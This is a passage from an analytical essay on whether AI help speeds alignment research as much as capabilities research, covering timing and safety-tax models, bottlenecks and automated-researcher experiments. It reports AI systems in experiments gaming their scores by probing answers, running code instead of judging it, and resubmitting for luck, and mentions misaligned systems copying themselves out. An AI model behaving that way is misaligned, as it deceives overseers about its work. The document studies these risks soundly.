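Progress can be plotted on a graph with the capabilities work done so far on the horizontal axis and the alignment work done so far on the vertical axis. Over the years, the world traces a path upwards and to the right. The slope of that path is each month's alignment work divided by the same month's capabilities work. Equal AI help multiplies both amounts by m, which makes the slope (m × L_S) / (m × L_K). The two m's cancel, so the world moves faster along the same path.

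In the original example, the path is a straight line through the point where both fields have done 100 units of work. To be safe, the world would need 150 units of alignment work by the time capabilities research reaches 100. In year 5, both fields have done 50 units, so alignment research would have to do 100 more units while capabilities research does 50. The path would have to be twice as steep from then on, which matches the break-even ratio.

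Christiano made a similar point about individual careers. An average piece of AI work brings everything forward a little, so the average contribution to changing where AI is heading is "almost by definition zero". He thinks people who care about the long term should be picky about which problems they work on. Bostrom likewise proposed making the path steeper, by speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

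So far, we have assumed that a fixed amount of alignment work must be done before a single deadline. If stronger systems need more alignment work, the graph instead has a boundary showing the minimum alignment work needed at each level of capability. The path must stay above this boundary.

*Safety tax functions* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes what such a boundary can look like. Some problems are "once-and-done". Engineers dealt with lossy signals by inventing error-correcting codes, and they can keep using that solution with little overhead. The boundary for such a problem rises until someone finds the solution, then stays flat. Other problems are ongoing. In computer security, each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings, so the boundary keeps rising. Most real problems are a mix of the two. Error-correcting codes permanently reduce efficiency a little,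 and many individual security holes can be fixed for good.

Cotton-Barratt measures capability and safety by the total work that has gone into each, in dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax is the ratio of the safety work a system needs to the capability work. At a tax of 10%, a developer needs to spend a tenth as much on safety as on capabilities. The tax can exceed 100% if a system needs more spending on safety than on capabilities.

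He expects the tax on a typical dangerous technology to start low, because a weak technology can't do much harm. It rises while people still have to discover how to make the technology safe, then settles at a steady level once nothing important is left to discover and only the running costs remain. For AI, he places the peak around when systems become mildly to moderately superintelligent. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether developers spend enough, followed by how suddenly it comes, how long it lasts and how high the tax stays afterwards.

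Speeding up both fields equally doesn't change where the path crosses the boundary. Suppose the alignment work needed rises with the square of the capabilities work, reaching 150 units when capabilities reach 100. If both fields progress equally, the path crosses the boundary when each has done about 67 units. Without AI help, this happens in year 6.7. With tenfold help from year 5, it happens two months after the help begins. In both cases, the same systems exist at the crossing, and researchers know the same amount about aligning them.

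Speed still matters to people who want to change the path in time. Cotton-Barratt notes that a sharp rise in the tax may be harder to coordinate around than a gradual one. In the example, a rise spread over 20 units of capabilities work takes two years without AI help and ten weeks with tenfold help. The rise is equally steep on the graph in both cases, but with AI help a company board or regulator has a tenth of the time to notice it and move resources to safety.

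A single boundary also makes the line between safe and unsafe look sharper than it is. Cotton-Barratt therefore draws several curves, each showing the safety work needed to keep the risk below some level. The curves lie close together for a well-understood problem, where being safer mostly means adding some redundancy, but they may be far apart for AI because nobody knows how hard the problem is. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the world passes through the same curves in the same order. But risk can also depend on how long the world stays at one point on the graph, in which case timing still matters.

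### Work that keeps calendar time

The result depends on AI speeding up everything that determines when the two fields finish. Some things alignment needs take months or years no matter how good the research tools are.

Take the example in which humans alone would finish alignment in year 10 and reach dangerous capability in year 15. Suppose one of alignment's last five years is a field trial, in which researchers watch how a system behaves over a full year of use. From year 5, AI makes everything except the trial ten times faster. The other four years of alignment work shrink to about five months, but the trial still takes a year, so alignment finishes in year 6.4, after dangerous capability arrives in year 6. Although the tools are equally good in both fields, alignment speeds up only about 3.6 times overall, because a fifth of its remaining work can't go faster.

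Capabilities research has slow steps too. If it also had to wait a year for a new data centre, dangerous capability would arrive in year 6.9, and alignment would come first again. This is why Christiano thinks hardware makes progress steadier. Making chips requires a lot of capital and long lags, so he thinks AI is less likely to have an overnight effect on hardware than on ideas. He would prefer it if making up for even a small shortage of computing power took a great deal of clever thinking. If clever ideas were enough, there might be much less time between when AI can start helping with alignment and when failing to solve it is catastrophic.

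The outcome therefore depends on which field has more work that AI can't speed up. Soares's four 25-year pieces of alignment work would be the extreme case, if AI can't shorten them. Cotton-Barratt leaves sequence and calendar time out of his graphs, but he notes that some safety work may only make sense once systems reach a certain capability. A researcher can't begin a year-long study of a system until the system exists, and if AI speeds up research, the next system may replace it after a month.

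The number of alignment researchers can also grow on a schedule that AI doesn't speed up. In the original example, alignment needs 150 units and capabilities need 100. If universities are training new alignment researchers who will triple the field's effort from year 6, alignment would finish in year 9 without AI help, a year before dangerous capability. If AI makes both fields ten times faster from year 5, dangerous capability arrives in year 5.5, before the new researchers start work. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, which is about deliberately building the AI abilities that alignment research needs, acknowledges that speeding up AI progress could hurt such "time-bottlenecked strategies".

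A model by the economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much this can matter. In it, an AI company divides its compute between customers, capabilities research and safety research. Capabilities research gets faster as the company's compute grows and its models improve. In the main scenario, this research is ten times as fast with the most advanced model as with the first, given the same compute. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, but its speed depends only on its share of the compute, so neither better models nor more total compute speeds it up.

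In this scenario, the company needs 18 months at full speed to go from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Safety research has to halve the danger from the last model about six times to bring the chance of catastrophe down to roughly 1% a month. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company uses all its compute for safety, so six take more than 17 months. At full speed, the company uses only 5% of its compute for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

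Gan fitted these numbers to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he writes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. The 75% is one of those judgements, so it is an input to the model rather than a finding. The scenario is better read as an illustration of what happens when AI speeds up capabilities research but not safety research. Extra months are very valuable in that case, but they would be worth much less if AI sped up both equally.

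Governments and courts also don't speed up just because research does. Sandberg (2018), writing about faster computing, warns that people may lose control because they can't keep track of fast change and because some parts of a system run much faster than others. He also notes that fast decisions may rest on very little data. So if safety depends on a treaty as well as on research, speeding up both kinds of research equally favours capabilities.

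### A shorter period of danger

Speed can also reduce risk. Gan distinguishes two sources of danger, using terms from Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in the world, and it builds up the longer the system is there. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capabilities advance. A company that slows down takes the same steps but spends longer with each system, which adds state hazard. If alignment and capabilities research speed up equally, the steps are the same and researchers know as much about alignment at each one as they would have otherwise, but less time passes between steps, so state hazard falls.

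Speeding up both kinds of research equally could greatly reduce the probability of catastrophe. If the hazards over a period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). In the example, the world spends five years with dangerous capability and no adequate alignment. At a hazard of 0.02 a month, H is 1.2 and the probability of catastrophe is about 70%. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the gap shrinks to six months, H falls to 0.12 and the probability is about 11%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely in any one month but likely over five years would therefore have good reason to want the help.

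Economists have made this argument about technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up all sectors together usually makes an eventual catastrophe less likely, because civilisation spends less time at each level of technology. They add that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, so with faster growth people start reducing the danger sooner. The 2025 version of the paper stresses that the argument requires some risky technology to exist already, because if stagnation were perfectly safe, there would be no dangerous period to shorten.

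A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a model of this kind, objected that the model seems to imply humanity would almost certainly survive if growth happened in an instant, because it would spend no time at any dangerous level. The reader's intuition was that such a jump would be very risky. Step hazard accounts for that intuition, because a civilisation that jumps to the end still takes every step on the way.

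Going faster could also make each step more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in a paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), say that running risky experiments earlier leaves their total risk unchanged unless the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. If the hazard rises with the square of the rate, running ten times as many experiments a month would bring a hundred times the monthly hazard for a tenth of the time, and so ten times the total risk. This might happen if staff who can investigate one strange result a week have to deal with ten.

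The example with the 70% and the 11% also assumes that a month is equally dangerous at either speed. But AI systems that make research ten times faster do so by doing far more work each month. If every task gives a misaligned system another chance to copy itself to an outside server, doing ten times as many tasks per month for a tenth as long leaves the total danger about the same. A shorter gap clearly helps against dangers that develop at human speed, such as a criminal group slowly working out how to misuse a model.

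A faster transition would also leave less time for other disasters before advanced AI arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the argument that if superintelligence came early, humanity might not have to survive dangerous synthetic biology first. Its main objection, that there would be less time to solve alignment, is much weaker if AI speeds up alignment research equally, because researchers would get the same work done in fewer years. But this benefit of a faster transition may be small. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, Bostrom thinks the risks of waiting without advanced AI are low compared with the risk of the transition to AI.

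In a conversation summarised by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Christiano said that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared, but that AI might help with other existential risks, and that he was highly uncertain about the overall effect. That uncertainty seems reasonable for a 20% speed-up, which removes only a few months. But a tenfold speed-up removes most of the time in which slow institutions could act, and any reduction in exposure to risk has to make up for that.

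### How developers respond to cheaper research

The model also assumes that developers keep dividing their effort between the two kinds of research as before. When research gets cheaper, they may buy more of it and divide it differently. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a similar problem, in which the price of compute falls.

In their model, several developers compete to build a new AI system. Each buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer is harmed. Cutting back on safety to win therefore puts the prize at risk, but the developer's rivals bear part of the harm if a disaster happens.

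Two equations describe what compute buys:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance and safety, and A and B are constants. Performance p grows with X_p at a rate set by β. Safety s is the odds of avoiding disaster, so s = 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance. It grows with X_s at a rate set by α, but it also depends on performance, through θ. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster unless the developer uses more compute for safety. If θ is zero, performance doesn't affect safety. If θ is negative, performance and safety rise together, as they might for self-driving cars if customers refuse to buy unsafe ones.

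The model is about compute, but it also applies to AI assistance that speeds up both kinds of research equally. In its equations, a tool that lets each unit of compute do ten times as much work on both performance and safety has the same effect as cutting the price of compute by 90%.

Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, a lower price makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. This is because a developer that doubles its spending on both kinds of research multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, for example, the threshold for θ is 1. When θ is 2, doubling the spending multiplies the odds by 0.71, so a 90% chance of avoiding disaster drops to 86%. When θ is 0.5, it multiplies the odds by 1.19, and the chance rises from 90% to about 91%. In the full model, developers can also change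 how they divide their compute, so the researchers repeatedly computed each developer's best response to the others until none could do better by changing.

On Cotton-Barratt's graph, the threshold θ = α/β separates a rising safety tax from a falling one. To keep s constant as performance improves, a developer has to raise X_s in proportion to X_p^(θβ/α). If θ is greater than α/β, that exponent is greater than 1, so safety needs a growing share of the compute. In other words, cheaper research makes disaster more likely when the safety tax is rising and less likely when it is falling.

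This is consistent with the result that equal speed-up changes nothing, because the two models hold different things fixed. In the timing model, the world eventually reaches dangerous capability, and AI help only changes when. The compute model leaves out timing. Developers buy as much compute as is worth buying before the contest ends, so they end up with more capable systems when compute is cheaper. Equal assistance can therefore do harm if it leads companies to build systems that are harder to make safe than the ones they would otherwise have built.

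It is hard to say how much weight to put on this. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety improves with compute in the same regular way that performance does, though they acknowledge that there is far less evidence for this. They checked their claims for many parameter values but did not prove them mathematically. Nobody knows the real value of θ, and it probably differs from one safety problem to another. It may be negative for getting a model to follow instructions, since customers want that anyway, and large for checking the work of a system that knows more than its checkers.

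The results change if only one developer gets cheaper compute, which is roughly the position of an AI company that keeps its best research model to itself. Unless θ is low, a small advantage makes disaster more likely because it intensifies the competition. As the advantage grows, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100%, because nobody else can compete and the leader can spend its cheap compute on safety. This last result depends on the prize being fixed. If the leader also gains from having a more capable system when no rival is close, it has a reason to keep improving performance.

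In the model, giving the advantage to the most careful developer is reliably better only when that developer thinks safety is much harder than its rivals do and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developers differ only a little, helping the careful one often makes things worse, because its rival falls behind and cuts back on safety to catch up. When a developer is careful because a disaster would harm it more, it is often safer to help the other one. The less careful developer then feels less pressure to race, and the careful one won't give up as much safety to keep up.

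In a more recent model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), cheaper or more plentiful resources can also either raise or lower the risk. Giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) earlier, but its effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Below that size, firms expect to gain from building AGI, while above it they race to build it even though they expect to lose by succeeding.

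## Does AI help capabilities research more than alignment research?

If AI helps capabilities research more than alignment research, alignment can finish late even if it was at first well on track to finish in time. Both fields involve a lot of coding and model training, but they also involve other tasks, and AI systems are much better at some of those than at others.

### Three kinds of research

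In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they can measure whether an idea worked. For example, a change to a language model worked if it lowers the model's error when predicting internet text. Ordinary experimental science takes more judgement. A biologist has to decide whether an experiment was sound, what else might explain the result and what to try next, but later experiments can show that she was wrong. In conceptual research, people can evaluate an idea only by thinking and arguing about it, with no later result to show who was right. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate.

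Evaluation gets harder in that order, and AI help should arrive in the same order, because a task is much easier to automate when people can tell whether a system did it well. Developers can train a system directly on a reliable score, or try many versions and keep the best. If the score is unreliable, the system may learn to cheat or to flatter its reviewers. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record of judging experimental science and mathematics, where experts often agree, and a much weaker record in philosophy and futurism.

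Both fields include easier and harder work. Alignment researchers can count how often a model cheats on a test, while capabilities researchers have to decide which expensive experiment to run next and interpret puzzling results. But some alignment research is conceptual. Researchers have to work out how a system more capable than any existing one might fail, propose remedies they can't yet test, and judge whether separate results together justify trusting the system. Some of these questions become testable later. For example, researchers once discussed deceptive AI only in theory, but now they run experiments on it.

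AI might be good at conceptual work anyway. Carlsmith, a philosopher, finds leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He also notes that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments, so its feedback could come faster, but he worries about how good that feedback would be.

He replies that automated experiments can improve the AI systems that do conceptual work. If AI systems could do experimental alignment research as well as the best human experts, they could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of checking difficult work, such as splitting a question into smaller ones or having two systems debate it. For example, researchers could plant an error in a sound argument and measure how often each method catches it. They could also train a system on problems that people can check, then see how it behaves on harder problems whose answers they have withheld.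 Better tools for looking inside models might show whether a system was trying to find the right answer or only a pleasing one. People could then use the best of these methods to train and check systems that do conceptual research.

This is a good plan, but it may not work for every question. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could judge new string theory research, no matter how cleverly the question was divided up or how many debates they heard. The plan also takes time. Conceptual research would speed up only after experimental research had, and capabilities research could speed up in the meantime. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI as good as top human alignment researchers without major untestable conceptual advances. If so, the delay would be shorter.

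Capabilities research is also hard to evaluate. Models already cheat on the coding tasks it depends on, and a flattering system might endorse a company's bad plan for building more advanced AI. Companies also want to automate biology and business strategy, where success is hard to measure, so they have a reason to pay for better evaluation methods, which alignment researchers could borrow. But those methods may come late if companies automate capabilities research before the other sciences. Alignment is at a further disadvantage because it is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work to train on. Somebody also has to do the tedious work of building tools and training methods for each kind of task, and companies may do it for capabilities research but neglect it for alignment.

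### Feedback that is both safe and direct

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) gives a more specific reason to expect AI to help the two kinds of research unequally. Griffin works on the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute and wrote the note for colleagues there. It starts from a choice that researchers in many fields face. For example, drug researchers can give a new drug to patients, which shows directly whether it works but may kill someone, or test it on cells in a dish, which is safe but may be a poor guide to its effect on people.

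Capabilities researchers can often get feedback that is fairly safe and direct. Suppose a company wants an AI system that is good at making money. It could train the system to increase the value of a virtual trading wallet, then a real one, and finally a whole company, by any legal means. Each step is closer to what the company wants, and the financial and legal risk rises only gradually. Even at the last step, an irresponsible company could probably learn from several attempts.

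The same applies to research ideas. Nobody can score a proposal for improving AI just by reading it, but a company can build the improved system and see whether it does better on benchmarks. Griffin claims only that the company can collect this feedback without causing a disaster, not that doing so is safe overall, since the improved system may be misaligned.

The direct test of an alignment method for superintelligence would be to build a superintelligence with it, but, as in Yudkowsky's argument about retries, nobody could learn from a failure. Researchers must therefore use indirect measures, such as human experts' ratings, and a system trained on those may learn only to produce research that looks good. Capabilities research could then keep improving as researchers correct their mistakes, while AI-made alignment research becomes more convincing but no more correct.

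How serious this is depends on how much we can learn from experiments on weaker systems, which is disputed, and on how much each model differs from the one before. One commenter on the note was fairly hopeful because AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models as companies release them more often. If the next model is only slightly more capable, testing the current one is nearly a direct test of the next. The test would be much less informative if the next model could do something dangerous that the current one couldn't do at all.

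The same reader objected that humans also find alignment difficult without a measurable goal. If poor feedback slows humans and AI systems equally, alignment research takes longer, but AI still speeds it up by the same factor. The factor falls only if poor feedback slows AI systems more than it slows humans. That is plausible for current systems, because developers have made them good at coding and mathematics largely by training them on answers that a computer can check. A doctoral student, by contrast, learns how to choose research questions with a supervisor's guidance and a few dozen examples.

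Griffin also describes the direct test in its most extreme form. Many useful questions about alignment can be tested safely and directly. For example, researchers can check whether a model trained not to cheat still behaves well after further training on long coding tasks. If most of the remaining work is of this kind, AI may help alignment and capabilities research about equally. Researchers who expect the decisive problems to appear only in much more capable systems have more reason to accept Griffin's argument.

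### A forecast for ten research areas

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to quantify considerations like these. It tries to predict the order in which AI would make ten areas of research ten times faster, but not the dates. Five of the areas are in safety and five are in capabilities. The author scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 meaning that the factor makes a large speed-up more likely.

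The factors, with their weights in brackets, were the quality of feedback (2.5), whether progress is limited by labour or compute (2.5), how much the work depends on engineering rather than new insight (1.5), how short the tasks are (1), how much companies want to automate the area (0.5), the risk that misaligned AI systems sabotage it (0.4) and how much training data there is (0.2). The author skimmed papers from each area and estimated the scores, then averaged them with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving more weight to the human judgement.

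| Research area | Field | Feedback | Labour or compute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | capabilities | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | capabilities | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | capabilities | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | capabilities | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | safety | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
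| AI control | safety | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | safety | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | capabilities | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | safety | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | safety | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

Agent scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Scalable oversight covers ways to supervise systems that may know more than their supervisors. The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas average 5.21.

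The two factors with the most weight, feedback and compute, almost cancel out. Capabilities research averages about 7.5 on feedback, compared with 3.4 for safety research, but safety research averages about 8.1 on compute, compared with 4.5 for capabilities research. The compute scores differ because many safety projects need more researchers, whereas pre-training research has to wait for expensive computing time. Most of the overall difference comes from the factors with less weight, especially engineering, sabotage and company incentives. If compute had a little over twice its current weight, the two overall averages would be equal.

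The author spent about a week on the forecast and says its conclusions are sensitive to the weights. The model leaves out human bottlenecks, how easily people can divide up the work, and researchers moving between areas. Better AI might also speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order would matter less. The overall scores measure how suitable each area is for AI help, so scores of 6.45 and 5.21 don't translate into speed-up factors.

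One reader objected that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs less taste and creativity. The research areas it considers all improve the current kind of language model. None resembles the invention of the transformer, the design on which those models are based, or OpenAI's experiments in making models much larger, which produced a new range of abilities. The author agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant if advanced AI came from a different approach. A list of routine improvements makes capabilities research look easier to automate than it may be. If dangerous capability requires another invention as important as the transformer, progress in both fields depends on new insights.

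### Bottlenecks

Even if AI were equally good at the tasks it could do in both fields, one field might contain more work that AI can't speed up. Let f be the share of a field's working time that AI speeds up, and let s be how many times faster it makes that share. The rest takes as long as before. Work that used to take a year now takes (1 − f) + f/s years, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The year-long field trial in the previous section is an example, with f = 0.8 and s = 10.

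Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI makes 90% of capabilities work and 60% of alignment work 20 times faster. A year of capabilities work then takes 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145 years, a speed-up of about 6.9. A year of alignment work takes 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.43 years, a speed-up of about 2.3. If humans alone would have finished alignment in 10 years and reached dangerous capability in 20, alignment now takes 4.3 years and dangerous capability takes 2.9. Alignment is therefore finished 1.4 years after dangerous capability arrives instead of 10 years before, even though AI speeds up the tasks it does by the same factor in both fields.

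More powerful AI widens the difference. If AI does its share of the work 100 times faster, capabilities research speeds up about 9.2 times and alignment research only about 2.5 times. Alignment research can never speed up more than 2.5 times in this example, because AI doesn't speed up 40% of the work. If AI instead helped with 80% of alignment work at the original 20 times speed, alignment research would speed up about 4.2 times, more than any increase in AI's speed alone could achieve.

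The formula could also favour alignment. If capabilities researchers spend half their time waiting for training runs and new chips, and AI makes the other half 20 times faster, their field speeds up only 1.9 times. Some bottlenecks affect both fields. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Alignment researchers who need people to review their code will have the same problem.

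*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the main obstacles to automating alignment research are institutional rather than a lack of intelligence, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticises what it calls the "big" version of the plan to automate alignment research, which assumes that a lack of AI capability is what limits the work. On that assumption, alignment research would become more productive as AI became more dangerous, and some forecasters have inferred that most of it will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

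In the formula, a smarter system increases s but may not change f. For example, if an outside research group has to wait three months for access to a company's newest model, a smarter model doesn't shorten the wait. Such barriers make the speed-up unequal only if alignment research faces more of them than capabilities research does, or if people work less hard to remove them from alignment research. The second seems likely, since a delay in capabilities research costs a company sales. But people can start removing institutional barriers now, without waiting for better AI.

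The formula treats f as fixed, which may be too pessimistic. Researchers can change how they work when one part of the work becomes faster. If choosing the right experiment takes a week of thought, and AI can run a hundred experiments in a day, it may be better to run them all and spend less time choosing.

### Experiments on alignment problems with a score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), found some support for that approach. They asked AI systems to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model represents humans who will one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

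The problem has a clear score, which is the share of the gap recovered between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers, and it gets 70% after learning from the weak model, the score is 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings and code on a forum, and reached 0.97. In total, the copies used 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing.

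Comparing a week of work by two people with 800 hours of AI work doesn't give a speed-up factor for alignment research. The systems could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, so they could adapt their methods to the test. Some cheated by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. On a set of coding problems where the model was supposed to judge whether a program was right, systems ran the program instead. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks.

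The methods worked less well outside the setting where AI found them. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and that another method that did well on mathematics made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only that method, and in a simple way, so this is weak evidence that the methods fail there. But a method that works only on the small models where AI found it doesn't speed up alignment.

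Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems. It also suggests that running many cheap experiments may make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. The hard part would then be designing tests that the AI systems can't cheat. That work would still take human time, and might account for much of the 40% in the invented example.

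*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten problems that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train a small model to behave better. They read earlier research, proposed a method and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the process repeated until the scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed.

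The researchers tried to make sure the improvements were real. They rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and kept one benchmark for each problem hidden from the AI systems. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and helped with almost every problem in longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

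For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the researchers then carried out. On all seven problems, the AI systems found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. The AI systems cost about $4 an hour, and the humans cost $150. Starting a new search from a human idea didn't improve the results.

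Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed. The AI systems had roughly 150 scored attempts at each problem, and the best of 150 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. The AI systems' best method might still have beaten people who could revise their work. But calculating a speed-up factor requires knowing how long those people would have taken to reach the same result, and the experiment doesn't show that.

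The team also tried the approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, tested more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten problems, so the result doesn't mean that Sonnet 5 did most of Anthropic's alignment work. But it is a much better sign than the earlier failure with Sonnet 4, because Sonnet 5 was working on the kind of model that companies sell.

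Cheating was fairly rare. The researchers confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these a system resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One system's reasoning read, "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the reported best methods depended on cheating. But these systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and one that was might be much harder to catch.

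Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow on harder problems. An AI system can test hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model has been working on a task for days. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where they think feedback is easier to get. Capabilities researchers also have to run long tests if they want models that can work for days, but a failed task is usually easy to notice, while a rare lapse in good behaviour may take many long runs to appear.

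### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that has no fixed score. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and the researchers who wrote the original paper graded it. The original findings weren't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer.

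The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

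The agents also made poor use of criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents added caveats when they needed to redesign the experiments. Better feedback alone may not be enough to automate research, because a system also has to abandon an approach when it isn't working.

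Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and nearly all the same failures appeared, so the original software is less likely to have caused them. They plan to test newer models, and a better result would quickly make this one out of date.

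Agents have also beaten human experts at capabilities tasks with a clear score. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment on training small language models about as capable as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Together with the alignment experiments, this suggests that how much AI helps depends mainly on whether the work can be scored reliably. Both fields include some work that can be and some that can't. AI help would therefore favour capabilities research if more of the remaining work is open-ended in alignment than in capabilities, which Carlsmith and Griffin both give reasons to expect. None of the experiments measured how much of either field is open-ended.

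### Measuring both fields

A direct comparison would measure how much sooner researchers in each field finished similar projects with help from the same AI systems. None of these experiments did that. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the existing data, mainly tests of what AI systems can do, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. It proposes measures to fill this gap, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital.

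High benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model gets the code and data from a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the test had become too easy to be useful. But Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't be used to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that doing so requires evidence from inside the companies.

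Outsiders get little of that evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Asking researchers how much faster they work with AI isn't a reliable substitute. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* notes that their estimates can be very wrong.

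Companies could get better evidence by pairing alignment and capabilities projects that their staff expected to take equally long, and deciding at random which to do with AI assistance. Outside experts would judge whether the finished work was sound. The projects would have to include open-ended ones, since a trial limited to problems with a score would probably make AI's speed-ups in the two fields look more equal than they are.

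## When a human-and-AI team does at least as well as humans alone

A trial that timed matched projects would show how much faster each field moves with AI assistance, but speed is only part of the comparison. A human-and-AI team can do "at least as well" as the same humans working alone in three senses. It might make as much alignment progress each year. It might make as much alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress. Or its conclusions might be as reliable, so that when it judges a system safe, it is right at least as often as the humans alone would have been.

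A human-and-AI team can easily make more alignment progress than humans alone but do worse on the balance between alignment and capabilities. Suppose humans alone would do 10 units of alignment work and 10 units of capabilities work in a year, and AI assistance raises these to 30 and 60. Alignment work triples, but the amount done per unit of capabilities work falls by half.

A team can also make progress while becoming less reliable. Suppose a company has a new method for aligning its next model. Without AI help, the method has a 40% chance of working, and the staff know this, so they don't release the model. With AI help, they raise the method's chance of working to 60%, but the AI-written research supporting it is so persuasive that they put the chance at 95% and release the model. Although the method has improved, the chance of releasing a misaligned model has risen from zero to 40%.

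### The argument from ignoring bad help

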